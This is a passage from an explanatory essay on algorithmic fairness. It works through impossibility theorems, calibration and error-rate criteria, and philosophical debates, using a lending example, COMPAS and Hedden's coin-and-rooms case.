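If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, only the first factor, the odds of repayment, can differ. These odds are 1.5 in group A and 0.43 in group B, so the false positive rate in group A must be 3.5 times as high as in group B.

Suppose the lender keeps its decisions about group A the same but approves 24 repayers and 4 defaulters in group B. Both groups now have a positive predictive value of 86% and a true positive rate of 80%, but the false positive rate is 20% in group A and 6% in group B. To raise group B's false positive rate to 20%, the lender would have to approve 10 more defaulters, and group B's positive predictive value would fall back to 63%.

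With the COMPAS base rates of 51% and 39%, a tool with equal predictive values and equal false negative rates would have a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was nearly 2, so the theorem explains why there was a gap but not its full size. Chouldechova also shows that if a higher-risk rating adds a fixed amount to a penalty, the average penalties of people who don't reoffend differ between groups by that amount times the gap in false positive rates. If the added penalty were a year of detention and the gap were 22 percentage points, the average difference would be about two and a half months.

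The formula has an exception when PPV is 100%, because the right-hand side is then zero whatever the base rate. A very cautious lender that approved 48 repayers in group A, 24 in group B, and no defaulters would satisfy both predictive parity and equalised odds, although it would still refuse 18 people who would have repaid. But 23% of the people it refused in group A would have repaid, compared with 8% in group B. If this share must also be equal across groups, only a perfect predictor can satisfy all the criteria.

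Miconi (2017), in *The impossibility of “fairness”*, adds Thorndike's ratio of people selected to people who would succeed. Dividing the formula for the selection rate by p gives this ratio as TPR + FPR × (1 − p)/p. If the error rates are equal and some people who would default are accepted, the ratio must be higher in the group with the lower base rate. Miconi shows that a tool that makes both kinds of mistake can fully equalise its error rates, its predictive values or Thorndike's ratio, but only one of the three.

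Parts of these criteria can still hold together. The lender that approves 24 repayers and 4 defaulters in group B satisfies equal opportunity, predictive parity and Thorndike's criterion (56/60 and 28/30 are both 0.93). The false positive rates still differ, and 27% of the people refused in group A would have repaid, compared with 8% in group B. Defrance and De Bie (2025), in *Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions*, looked for every workable combination of seven common criteria for yes-or-no decisions. They counted a combination as possible only if it left a real range of decisions open over a range of unequal base rates. They found 12 combinations to which no other criterion could be added, seven with two criteria and five with three. A regulator could therefore ask for some sets of two or three of these criteria, but no set of four.

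### The theorem for scores

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores, without assuming any threshold. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people who would repay have the same average score in each group.
- Balance for the negative class: people who would default have the same average score in each group.

The balance conditions are weaker than equalised odds applied to scores, because they require only the averages to match. Even so, the three conditions can all hold only if predictions are perfect or base rates are equal.

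To see why, let y be the average score of people who would repay and x the average score of those who would default. If a score is calibrated, a group's scores add up to the number of people in it who would repay, because a share s of those who score s repay. With the lender's numbers, this gives

Group A: 60y + 40x = 60

Group B: 30y + 70x = 30

Under the balance conditions, x and y are the same in both equations. Group A's equation gives x = 1.5 × (1 − y), and group B's gives x = 0.43 × (1 − y). Both can be true only if y = 1 and x = 0, which means everyone who would repay scores 1 and everyone who would default scores 0. The lender's calibrated scores instead average 0.79 in group A and 0.63 in group B for people who would repay, and 0.31 in group A and 0.16 in group B for people who would default.

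By the same reasoning, calibration conflicts with demographic parity for scores. Calibration requires each group's average score to equal its base rate, so the averages here must be 0.6 and 0.3.

When base rates are equal, all three conditions can hold, but a score that meets them may not be useful. If both groups repaid at 45%, the lender could meet the conditions by giving everyone a score of 0.45, but that score wouldn't help it choose borrowers. A more informative score that also meets the conditions may not exist. If people with the same features must get the same score, deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, so probably no fast method works in every case.

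Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version. Suppose each condition holds to within a relative error ε, such as 1%, and let

f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4)

Then either the base rates differ by at most f(ε), or people who would repay have an average score of at least 1 − f(ε) in both groups. For ε = 1%, f is about 0.105. The lender's base rates differ by 0.3, so its repayers would need to average at least 0.895. For ε = 5%, f is 0.32, and the theorem no longer restricts this lender because the general bound is loose. With 5% of slack in every condition, the lender's own two equations still require repayers in group A to average about 0.89.

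A lender that insists on calibration can try to equalise only one of the two averages. In the method that *On Fairness and Calibration* proposes, the lender picks random people from the group with the more accurate scores and replaces their scores with the group's base rate. This keeps the scores calibrated but makes them less informative.

To bring the average for group A's repayers down from 0.79 to 0.63, the lender would have to replace 86% of the scores in group A with 0.6. The average for people in group A who would default would then rise from 0.31 to 0.56, while group B's would stay at 0.16. Matching the averages for people who would default is impossible with these scores. Group B's average would have to rise to 0.31, but replacing every score in the group with its base rate only raises it to 0.30. The paper reports the same problem with equalising false positives in the COMPAS data.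 It also proves that if the original scores can't be improved, no calibrated alternative makes fewer errors than replacing scores this way.

### How much unfairness there has to be

These theorems show that some criterion must fail, but give little information about how badly. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) derives an exact equation for the size of the failures. The equation assumes that the score is globally calibrated, meaning that among everyone who scores s, across all groups, a share s would repay. Groups with the same score may still repay at different rates.

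Elzayn and Goldin measure two kinds of unfairness. Miscalibration is the gap between the groups' repayment rates among people with the same score. Imbalance is the gap between the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome. They add up the gaps of each kind, giving more weight to scores and outcomes that are common and that include many people from both groups. (The weight is the share of all applicants at that score or outcome, times g × (1 − g), where g is group A's share of them.) The identity is then

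miscalibration + imbalance = mean squared error × (group A's share of repayers − group A's share of defaulters)

The proof splits up the covariance between repayment and membership of group A, a measure of how far the two go together:

1. Because the score is globally calibrated, the covariance between repayment and group equals miscalibration plus the covariance between score and group.
2. The covariance between score and group equals imbalance plus the difference in shares times the variance of the score.
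3. The covariance between repayment and group also equals the difference in shares times the variance of repayment. Miscalibration and imbalance therefore add up to the difference in shares times (variance of repayment − variance of the score). For a globally calibrated score, the expression in brackets is the mean squared error.

We can apply this to the lender in the running example by treating approval and refusal as two scores. Of the 94 people the lender approved, 72 would repay, so each gets a score of 0.766. Of the 106 it refused, 18 would repay, so each gets 0.170. The mean squared error of these scores is 0.159. Group A supplies 60 of the 90 repayers (0.667) and 40 of the 110 defaulters (0.364), a difference of 0.303. Multiplying the error by this difference gives a total of 0.048.

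All of it is miscalibration, because the lender's equal error rates leave no imbalance. The gap among approved applicants (86% versus 63%) contributes 0.0255, and the gap among refused applicants (27% versus 10%) contributes 0.0226.

The same calculation works for both sets of calibrated scores from the discussion of COMPAS: the detailed scores behind these decisions and the scores based only on an applicant's neighbourhood.

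| Score | Mean squared error | Miscalibration | Imbalance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve or refuse | 0.159 | 0.048 | 0 | 0.048 |
| Detailed scores | 0.118 | 0 | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| Neighbourhood only | 0.185 | 0 | 0.056 | 0.056 |

Every row has the same applicants, so the totals differ only because the accuracy differs. Elzayn and Goldin conclude that accuracy and fairness go together in yes-or-no predictions, although improving a particular measure of fairness may reduce accuracy.

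They checked this on four standard data sets: COMPAS, US census incomes, German credit records and a Portuguese bank's marketing campaign. As they gave models more features, the total of miscalibration and imbalance fell in line with the error, while the split between the two shifted. Since the identity has to hold, these results were a check on the estimates.

Elzayn and Goldin tested existing fairness methods from Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360. Methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase another. They also tended to reduce accuracy, which raised total unfairness. When Elzayn and Goldin penalised a model for imbalance among COMPAS defendants who reoffended, the imbalance among those who didn't grew until it changed direction.

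A small total can hide large gaps, because gaps in opposite directions cancel. A score that favours group A among repayers and group B among defaulters could have almost no total imbalance, though repayers in group B and defaulters in group A would both have reason to complain. Elzayn and Goldin acknowledge this and don't treat the total as a moral verdict. A method that raises the total may still be worth using if the gap it closes matters more than the one it opens.

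### Dropping the assumptions

Researchers have tried to avoid the conflict by dropping different assumptions. The mildest change is to stop requiring exact equality. Elzayn and Goldin cite experiments by Bell and colleagues (2023) in which models, especially accurate ones, could often satisfy several criteria at once if small violations were allowed.

In the running example, if predictive values and true positive rates are equal across groups, group A's false positive rate must be 3.5 times group B's. Rates of 20% and 6% are 14 points apart. A more accurate model might have rates of 7% and 2%, which would pass a test that allowed a five-point gap, but the ratio would still be 3.5. If a positive prediction meant jail instead of a loan, innocent people in group A would be 3.5 times as likely to be jailed as those in group B, and the low rates might not matter to them.

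Another assumption is that the same output has to meet both criteria. According to *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, Reich and Vijaykumar (2020) dropped it by requiring calibration only of the scores and equal error rates only of the decisions based on them, and worked out when suitable scores exist. The lender in the running example already meets both requirements, since its detailed scores are calibrated within groups and its decisions have error rates of 20% in each group. But repayers' average scores still differ between groups, and so do the predictive values of the decisions. The approach therefore satisfies two criteria people care about, but not the stronger versions that conflict.

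The theorems also assume a yes-or-no outcome. Elzayn and Goldin give an example in which the outcome can be any number from 0 to 1, which could be the share of a loan that someone repays. Suppose these shares are spread evenly, and the lender can predict only whether someone will repay more than half. The lender gives those people a score of 0.75 and everyone else 0.25, which are the correct averages. Group A makes up 90% of the high scorers and 10% of the low scorers, and among people with the same score, group membership is unrelated to how much they repay.

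The score is then calibrated in both groups, and people who repay the same share get the same score regardless of group. Both criteria hold even though group A repays 70% on average, group B repays 30%, and the predictions are imperfect. This is possible because the score jumps at the halfway point. The criteria conflict again if the average score never rises faster than the outcome and group A's share of borrowers only rises (or only falls) as the outcome increases.

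In every proof so far, the base rates are fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* lets people respond to the lender's rule. In its model, someone makes the effort to become creditworthy if the cost of doing so is no more than

stakes × (TPR − FPR)

where the stakes are how much better off a loan makes them. The lender first equalises the error rates, then adjusts the stakes in each group until the base rates match. After that, nothing stands in the way of predictive parity.

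In one of the paper's examples, the costs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 in one group and 1 in the other. With the error rates of the lender in the running example and stakes of 1 for everybody, 73% of the first group and 34% of the second would make the effort. To close that gap, the lender would have to raise the stakes for the second group to about 2.7, perhaps by offering its members larger loans or lower interest rates. The lender would then treat approved borrowers differently by group, which looks like disparate treatment.

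In the model, stakes must be unequal when one group faces systematically higher costs. Otherwise, equal stakes can work, though sometimes only by discouraging people from making the effort. The approach can't help when the outcome is already settled, as with a medical diagnosis.

Stewart and colleagues (2024) weakened calibration by allowing average scores to be too high or too low by the same amount in each group. Matsui Smola and Smola's proof covers this case too. If the balance conditions hold, a group's average score is x + p × (y − x), so the gap between the groups' averages is (y − x) times the gap in base rates. The weaker condition requires these two gaps to be equal, so y − x must be 1, and the scores must again be perfect.

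Requiring only that groups have equal repayment rates at each score, a weaker form of calibration, doesn't remove the conflict either. If the whole distribution of scores must also be the same across groups among people with the same outcome, replacing each score with its actual repayment rate would give a calibrated and balanced score, which would have to be perfect.

The conflict disappears only if the calibration requirement is made very weak. The lender could, for instance, require only that each group's base rate lie between the lowest and highest scores in that group. If it then gave everyone it approves a score of 0.8 and everyone it refuses a score of 0.2, it would meet this requirement and keep the error rates equal across groups. But only 63% of the people in group B who score 0.8 would repay.

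Matsui Smola and Smola's main theorem covers any criterion that compares the average of some quantity across groups, such as the share of people with high incomes, and it holds even when base rates are equal. If the features are distributed differently in the two groups, then for any finite list of such criteria that the groups satisfy, there is another that they fail.

Suppose half of group A have both a high income and a steady job, and the other half have neither. In group B, half have only a high income and half have only a steady job. The groups match on income and on employment, but a lender that requires both would approve half of group A and nobody in group B. Also comparing the share of each group that has both would reveal this difference, but with enough features some other difference would remain.

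The theorem is a reason to distrust a fairness certificate based on a checklist, but it treats any difference between the groups' features as potential unfairness, including differences no lender would use. A finite list of criteria can be enough if the auditor cares only about a limited class of models, such as those that add up a fixed set of features. And the differences a good list leaves out may be tiny. In the COMPAS data, the difference that remained after the two best-chosen criteria was too small to measure.

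## Which criteria fairness requires

If fairness requires all of the conflicting criteria, the theorems imply that anyone who makes imperfect predictions about groups with different base rates will be unfair whatever they do. But if fairness never required some of the criteria, a lender, for example, can fail those without doing anything wrong. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, points out that much of the technical literature uses the term "fairness tradeoff", which assumes that the criteria on both sides measure something that matters morally.

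### People, coins and rooms

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) tests eleven criteria on an invented case in which the predictions seem perfectly fair. Each person receives a coin at random and then goes at random to room A or room B. The coins are biased, and each has a label giving its true chance of landing heads. An algorithm uses the number on each person's label as their score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5.

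Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
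| False positive rate | 3/10 | 4/10 |
| False negative rate | 1/10 | 4/10 |
| Correct share of heads predictions | 9/12 | 6/10 |
| Correct share of tails predictions | 7/8 | 6/10 |
| False positive rate ÷ false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 4/20 | 8/20 |
| Share predicted to get heads | 12/20 | 10/20 |
| Predicted heads ÷ actual heads | 1.2 | 1 |

Each line corresponds to a criterion that requires the two rooms to match, and the rooms differ on every line. The eleventh criterion, calibration within groups, can't fail here because every score is the coin's true chance.

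Hedden's argument has three premises:

1. If a perfectly fair algorithm can violate a criterion, fairness does not require that criterion.
2. The algorithm that reads the labels is perfectly fair.
3. That algorithm violates ten of the eleven criteria.

Fairness therefore requires none of the ten criteria. The third premise is a matter of arithmetic, so the argument depends mostly on the claim that the algorithm is fair. Hedden uses "unfair" to mean unfair to individuals in virtue of their membership of a group. The algorithm ignores which room people are in, the labels are not a proxy for the room, and no other method could be expected to predict better. If the algorithm is *perfectly* fair, violating the ten criteria doesn't count even slightly against an algorithm, which would also rule out the compromise view that each criterion is one consideration among several.

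Someone might object that guesses about coins are too trivial to be unfair. Hedden replies that the algorithm would still be fair if its predictions came with payoffs. He adds that beliefs alone may wrong people. For example, in 1995 the Black historian John Hope Franklin was hosting a dinner at the Cosmos Club when a woman, apparently believing he worked there, handed him her coat check and asked him to fetch her coat.

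### Why the error rates differ

The rooms differ in how close people are to the threshold. Everyone in room B is near it, and the algorithm gets 40% of them wrong. In room A, it gets wrong 25% of the people with 0.75 coins and 12.5% of the others. The algorithm treats marginal cases, those near the threshold, the same way in both rooms, but error rates also count everyone further away. This problem, inframarginality, is also why the lender's calibrated scores could fail predictive parity.

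The lender uses calibrated detailed scores and a single threshold, and its groups have equal error rates despite different base rates. The rooms are the reverse case, with equal base rates and different error rates. Both cases are possible because error rates at a shared threshold depend on how people's risks are spread around it, and the base rate is only part of that. The lender is therefore a counterexample to Long's claim that a calibrated score and a uniform threshold always produce a higher false positive rate in the group with the higher base rate, though they often do.

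Equalising the error rates in the rooms would mean making the algorithm's predictions worse for room A, with 8 mistakes instead of 4. Nobody can improve the predictions for room B, because the labels already contain all the available information.

### Coins, rooms and real people

A credit score is a rate among other people with similar records and may fit a particular applicant badly, whereas a coin's label gives the chance for that coin itself. Hedden replies that the argument doesn't depend on coins. If an algorithm gives each person a score equal to their real probability of some behaviour, such as default, and those people are then assigned to rooms at random, the error rates may differ between rooms. But the algorithm isn't unfair to anyone because of their room, even if past injustice shaped the features it uses.

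This answers the worry about chance, but it assumes that every score is right for the person who gets it. The redlining lender's calibrated scores were wrong for many reliable borrowers, and its unequal true positive rates were a sign of this. Hedden's case shows that error rates can be unequal without unfairness when no one could predict better, but few lenders are in that position. Hedden accepts that violating the other criteria may be evidence of unfairness, though the strength of that evidence depends on the mix of clear and unclear cases in each group.

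Hedden's rooms also differ from race and sex, which influence the features people have and have been the basis of oppression. Hedden acknowledges this but replies that one counterexample is enough to show that a condition isn't necessary. That is true if the condition is meant to hold between any two groups. But a critic can claim that equal accuracy matters only between groups with a certain history, and a case about rooms can't refute that.

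Seth Lazar and Jake Stone take this view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and someone could improve it without unreasonably compromising predictions for the advantaged group. They are especially concerned about gaps in accuracy that result from earlier injustice, because using a model with such gaps reinforces that injustice. Their view has the same implication as Hedden's for the rooms, where no improvement is possible, but a different one for the applicants with empty credit files. If banks had excluded group B in the past, and rent records would show who repays, a lender that didn't collect those records would be using an unfair model, even if its scores were calibrated.

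Hedden would attribute that unfairness to society or to how the lender uses the scores. He compares the problem to congestion pricing, which may burden poorer drivers. A government could exempt them, but it would do better to keep charging them and cut their income tax. Similarly, it may be better to leave a fair algorithm alone and pay reparations, reform the courts or change the thresholds. He grants that such measures are often politically impossible, and that people should then sometimes modify or abandon a fair algorithm. Both sides could tell the lender to buy the rent records, though they would still disagree about whether its existing model was unfair.

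### Does calibration survive?

Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, disputes the usual argument for calibration, that it makes a score mean the same thing for everyone. In her example, Emily is a white woman aged 20 with a risk score of 8. Among people with that score, the outcome occurs in 80% of each of four groups (Black people, white people, 20-year-olds and 35-year-olds), so the tool is calibrated by race and by age. But the outcome occurs in 92.5% of the men with that score, 67.5% of the women, and 70% of white women aged 20. Emily belongs to several of these groups, and their different rates suggest different probabilities for her.

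Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Calibration by race would determine what Emily's score means only if race were the right reference class for her. It would determine what everyone's score means only if no other fact about anyone, such as their sex or a disability, were relevant. Multicalibration, which calibrates a model for many overlapping groups, reduces the problem without removing it. Hu adds that anyone who could always find the right class would not need calibration, because they could look up each person's probability.

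Hu leaves open whether calibration has some other justification. A plausible one is that a failure of calibration can reveal a mistake that someone could fix, even though passing the test guarantees Emily very little. A judge who detained everyone with a score of 8 would detain women whose average risk was much lower than that of the men. Correcting this requires no view about Emily's true probability, only the knowledge that the scores are too high for women as a group.

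Hedden says only that calibration is "perhaps" required, and he notes that it can conflict with ignoring group membership. If the coins had no labels, but everyone knew that those in room A land heads 10% of the time and those in room B 30%, only an algorithm that used the room could be calibrated within each room. He would rather let the algorithm use group membership than give up calibration, but US lenders can't legally make that choice.

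Others doubt that fairness requires calibration. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that people don't think a lack of calibration makes ordinary hiring unfair, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) argues that calibration concerns what to believe about a person, whereas fairness usually concerns what to do. She imagines an exam that measures women's knowledge more reliably than men's, and holds that whether the exam is unfair to men depends on whether the errors raise or lower their grades.

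Long has a good answer to the claim that calibration concerns only belief, which is that a judge's false belief about what scores mean can lead to unequal treatment. Suppose a score of 8 means an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants and 60% for Black defendants, and a judge who doesn't know this detains everyone with an 8. The effect is the same as using accurate scores and detaining Black defendants at 6 and white defendants at 8.

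Benjamin Eva's counterexample to calibration, which Hu discusses, concerns an insurer's kind of problem. An algorithm scores drivers by their credit records alone.

| Drivers | Credit record | Accident rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | Good | 3/80 | 1/20 |
| Young | Bad | 3/80 | 1/10 |
| Old | Good | 1/40 | 1/20 |
| Old | Bad | 1/20 | 1/10 |

A score of 1/20 corresponds to different accident rates for young and old drivers, so calibration by age fails. But if the four groups are the same size, young and old drivers have the same average score and the same average accident rate. Eva concludes that the algorithm is fair to both ages. Hu is unconvinced, because credit records don't predict accidents among young drivers, yet those with bad credit get twice the score of those with good credit. She also argues that an old driver with good credit, whose score is too high compared with a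 young driver's, is not helped by the fact that old drivers with bad credit get scores that are too low. Her objection seems right, at least if we owe fairness to individuals.

Eva's own criterion, base-rate tracking, requires the gap between two groups' average scores to equal the gap between their base rates. The idea is that a difference in treatment needs a matching difference between the groups. Scores that are calibrated within groups always meet this criterion, including the redlining lender's, so base-rate tracking is even less able than calibration to detect that kind of discrimination.

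### Which people count as alike

Loi, Herlitz and Heidari argue in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions* that a decision rule is unfair if people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes don't have equal chances. In lending, the fairness criterion then depends on what justifies giving a loan to one applicant and not another. If the justification is whether they would repay, the principle leads to equalised odds. If nothing about the applicants justifies a difference, it leads to demographic parity.

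Long thinks the important question is how a decision-maker weighs the risk of each mistake. The right threshold depends on how bad each mistake is, as it did for the lender. If wrongful detention does more harm in one group, that group should have a higher threshold, but a difference in base rates alone does not justify different thresholds. Equalising false positive rates changes the thresholds regardless of how bad the mistakes are. If a high risk score brought a cash benefit instead of detention, equal false positive rates would require a higher threshold for Black defendants, who would then find it harder to get the money.

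To show that unequal false positive rates aren't unfair in themselves, Long describes a teacher who grades two sections of a course. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and section 2 has the reverse. The teacher gives 10 Bs in section 1 and 20 in section 2, and 80% of the Bs in each section are correct. So 2 of the 20 A papers in section 1 get a B, compared with 4 of the 10 in section 2. Filbert, who wrote one of those 4, complains that students who deserved an A were four times as likely to get a B in his section. Long replies that Filbert can complain about the mistake, but not that the teacher was unfair to section 2.

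We can't tell from these numbers whether Filbert has a complaint. If every A paper had the same chance of getting a B by mistake, that rate would be the same in both sections, and the Bs would be correct less often in section 1. To produce the actual numbers, the A papers in section 2 must have looked weaker to the teacher. Perhaps they were closer to the borderline, in which case Long is right. But the teacher may have expected less of section 2, or the rubric may have missed what its students did well, and then Filbert does have a complaint.

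David Gray Grant, who described "evidentiary unfairness", worries about people in Filbert's position. He defends a revised version of equalised odds that compares people who are equally qualified at the time of the decision, whatever happens later. In many cases, being qualified means having a real chance of success above the threshold. Everyone with a 0.6 coin then counts as a heads person, even if the coin lands tails. On this version, Hedden's algorithm makes no mistakes in either room, so the rooms are no longer a counterexample. Refusing a reliable borrower because of a poor address still counts as a mistake.

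The drawback is that nobody can observe these chances directly. An auditor can count who repaid but can't check who had a 60% chance of repaying. Grant accepts that fairness may depend on facts that decision-makers don't know. His criterion still conflicts with calibration in some cases where base rates differ.

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Fabian Beigang's proposal to keep both predictive parity and equalised odds by applying them only to matched people, who are alike except in the protected attribute. Suppose the lender's detailed scores reflect everything else that matters about applicants, and an auditor picks 100 people from a larger pool of group B so that their mix of scores matches group A's. These 100 people would then have the same error rates and positive predictive value as group A. The conflict disappears because the matched groups have equal base rates.

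The verdict then depends heavily on how applicants are matched. An auditor who matched them only by neighbourhood would judge the redlining lender fair. Matching would be impossible in Hedden's rooms, because no coin in room A has the same label as a coin in room B. Matching also assumes that race or sex can be separated from everything that goes with it, which some philosophers deny.

### Criteria as evidence

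Hellman proposes comparing the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate across groups, because it seems to show how an institution balances the two mistakes. Airport security accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a terrorist. Criminal courts do the opposite, following the jurist William Blackstone's view that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. A system that applied the airport's balance to Black defendants and the court's to white defendants would discriminate. COMPAS's ratio was about 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants.

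Hellman thinks unequal ratios are a reason to investigate, especially when the group has suffered discrimination, but not proof of unfairness. If the police arrested 100 people at random, and another 100 on strong evidence, a court that used the same standard of proof for everyone would still produce different ratios for the two groups. In other cases the data may be wrong, for example because arrests partly reflect where police patrol. Or the data may be accurate, but using them may add to an earlier wrong, which Hellman calls "compounding injustice". If people who suffered abuse as children reoffend more often, a parole board that counts this against them penalizes them for what someone else did.

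Hellman thinks the best remedy is usually a more accurate model. If unstable housing predicts reoffending for white people but not for Black people, a model could use race to determine when housing counts and still apply one cutoff to everyone. She argues that US law forbids less of this use of race than designers assume.

Aziz Huq would judge a risk tool by whether it does more good than harm to a racial minority as a whole, including potential victims of crime. Hellman objects that a benefit to some members of a group can't make up for unfairness to others. An exam that gave skilled men undeserved low grades would be unfair to them even if less skilled men then faced less competition for jobs.

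### Is the algorithm the right thing to judge?

Green and Hu (2018), quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, argued that treating a conflict between statistics as an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory". Narayanan co-wrote the textbook that sorts the criteria into three families, and he now thinks that fairness belongs to whole institutions, including the people who run them and the rules for appeal. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), he considers it close to meaningless to ask whether an algorithm alone is fair.

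Even if ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS, people could still ask whether a state may jail someone for a crime they haven't committed. Narayanan cites a survey by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson that asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending time in jail. The answers implied that detention is justified only for people who pose an extremely high risk of serious crime, and that no existing tool can identify them. If so, the main injustice would remain after error rates were equalized across races.

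A hiring tool might likewise treat every race equally and still be useless. Reporters found that one tool scored the same video interview much higher after they added a bookshelf to the background. Narayanan says that vendors advertise their bias audits but, as far as he knows, have never let outsiders test whether the products predict job performance. Employers mostly use such tools for low-paid jobs, so the burden falls on poorer applicants. Comparisons within a single system would not reveal this.

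Technical analysis also cannot always determine how much inequality is acceptable. In 2016 Amazon offered free same-day delivery in neighbourhoods it said it had chosen for cost and efficiency, which left out many Black residents in some cities. Overall, white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in a qualifying area. Narayanan thinks democratic politics should decide how far Amazon should make up for centuries of injustice, and a definition written by scholars will meet fierce resistance if the public rejects the values behind it.

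Fleisher suggests the best reply in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*. He argues that the main problems with the criteria arise because auditors mistake them for necessary conditions for fairness and developers mistake them for sufficient ones. If they are evidence instead, a gap between groups can prompt an investigation without deciding its result. Narayanan partly agrees. He accepts the criteria as diagnostics and credits public scrutiny of biased algorithms with some real fixes. His objection is strongest against a company that passes a test and does nothing further.

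One of his own examples also shows why the statistics remain useful. When Kentucky introduced risk scores for bail, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. This happened because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed cities did, not because of the scores themselves. Within the same county, Black and white defendants saw similar increases in release. An audit of the algorithm alone would have missed this, but researchers found it by comparing release rates between groups, which covered the judges' decisions as well as the tool.

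## Individual and causal definitions of discrimination

The criteria discussed so far mostly compare averages between a few large groups. A lender can satisfy them and still treat many people within each group badly.

### Combinations of groups

Suppose the lender approves 45 of 100 applicants in each group, and each group has 50 men and 50 women.

| | Men approved | Women approved | Total approved |
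|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 45 of 100 |
| Group B | 5 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 45 of 100 |
| Both groups | 45 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 90 of 200 |

Demographic parity holds between the groups and between the sexes, but women in group A and men in group B have a 10% chance of a loan, compared with 80% for everyone else. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives a more extreme example, in which a model selects every Black man, every white woman and nobody else, and so selects half of each race and half of each sex.

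With two attributes, an analyst can simply check all four combinations. With 18 yes-or-no attributes there are 262,144, and many would contain few people or none. Nor can an imperfect model treat every conceivable subgroup equally, because one subgroup consists of exactly the people it got wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore have the analyst choose a class of subgroups that fairly simple rules can define, such as "women over 60 with a disability". For every subgroup g in the class, they require

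(share of people who are in g) × |selection rate in g − overall selection rate| ≤ γ

where γ is a tolerance. For women in group A, the left-hand side is 0.25 × 0.35, or about 0.09. Multiplying by the subgroup's size makes the protection weak for small minorities. If a subgroup made up 1% of applicants and the lender refused all of them, the figure would be only 0.0045.

To find the worst violation, an auditor has to find the subgroup whose membership best predicts the decisions. Kearns and colleagues prove that this is as hard as a standard learning problem for which there is probably no algorithm that is always fast. But ordinary learning algorithms often work well on such problems, and they used linear regression to audit models on crime data with 18 protected attributes. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites 2019 experiments in which common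 fairness methods often equalised rates for each attribute separately but left substantial gaps between subgroups defined by combinations of attributes.

### Multicalibration

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, extend calibration to many subgroups in a similar way. A score is multicalibrated for a collection of subgroups if, in every subgroup S and for every score v,

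|average chance of repayment among members of S who score v − v| ≤ α

where α is again a tolerance. (The full definition makes an exception for very small sets of people.) The subgroups can overlap, and they don't have to involve a protected attribute.

This can expose the redlining lender, whose scores were calibrated within both groups. It gave all 100 applicants in the southern neighbourhood a score of 0.2. Suppose 25 of them have steady jobs, 5 in group A and 20 in group B, and 60% of those 25 would repay. If the collection includes people with steady jobs, the lender has to raise their scores to 0.6 and lower the others' to about 0.07, which it could do without knowing anyone's group. With a threshold of 0.5, it would refuse 1 applicant in group A who would repay instead of 4, and 4 in group B instead of 16.

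Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a lender can make any score multicalibrated without losing accuracy, whereas imposing demographic parity or equalised odds can reduce accuracy. But the method only helps people whom the data can distinguish, so it does nothing for the applicants with empty credit files. It also relies on the recorded outcomes being correct.

### Treating similar people similarly

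Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, in *Fairness Through Awareness*, compare individuals instead of groups. They require, for any two people x and y,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

M(x) is the probability distribution over the outcomes x might receive, D measures how far apart two such distributions are, and d measures how different x and y are for the task. For a yes-or-no decision, D can be the difference between two people's chances of approval. If d is 0.1 for two loan applicants, their chances of approval can then differ by at most 10 percentage points.

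This rules out most sharp cutoffs. Suppose d is the difference between two applicants' chances of repaying. The lender with detailed calibrated scores approves everyone who scores 0.5 and nobody who scores 0.3, so people who are 0.2 apart are treated completely differently. The most profitable rule that meets the condition approves each applicant with probability equal to their score. Under this rule, the lender's average profit falls from 50 to about 43, and the gap in approval rates between the groups grows from 18 to 30 percentage points.

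So treating similar people similarly can make groups less equal. Dwork and colleagues show that this condition guarantees roughly equal selection rates only if the groups are similar, meaning that one group's distribution can be turned into the other's by moving people a short distance on average, as measured by d.

The main difficulty is choosing the distance measure d. The condition forbids redlining if d treats two applicants who differ only in their address as identical, but permits it if d counts an address in the south as a large difference. Dwork and colleagues expect a regulator to impose the measure or a civil rights organisation to propose one, and they want it to be public and open to revision. They admit that justifying access to such a measure is among the most challenging parts of their approach.

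Others have tried to make the task easier. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) describes Ilvento's proposal to involve a human arbiter. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* has the learning algorithm query only a limited number of pairs, but someone still has to decide how similar the people in each pair are.

Judging whether two people are similar may require taking group membership into account. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, the most talented students in one group go into engineering and the most talented in the other go into finance. An employer that ignores the groups and recruits only from finance gets the best students from one group and weaker ones from the other. A good measure of similarity would treat the first group's engineers as similar to the second group's financiers.

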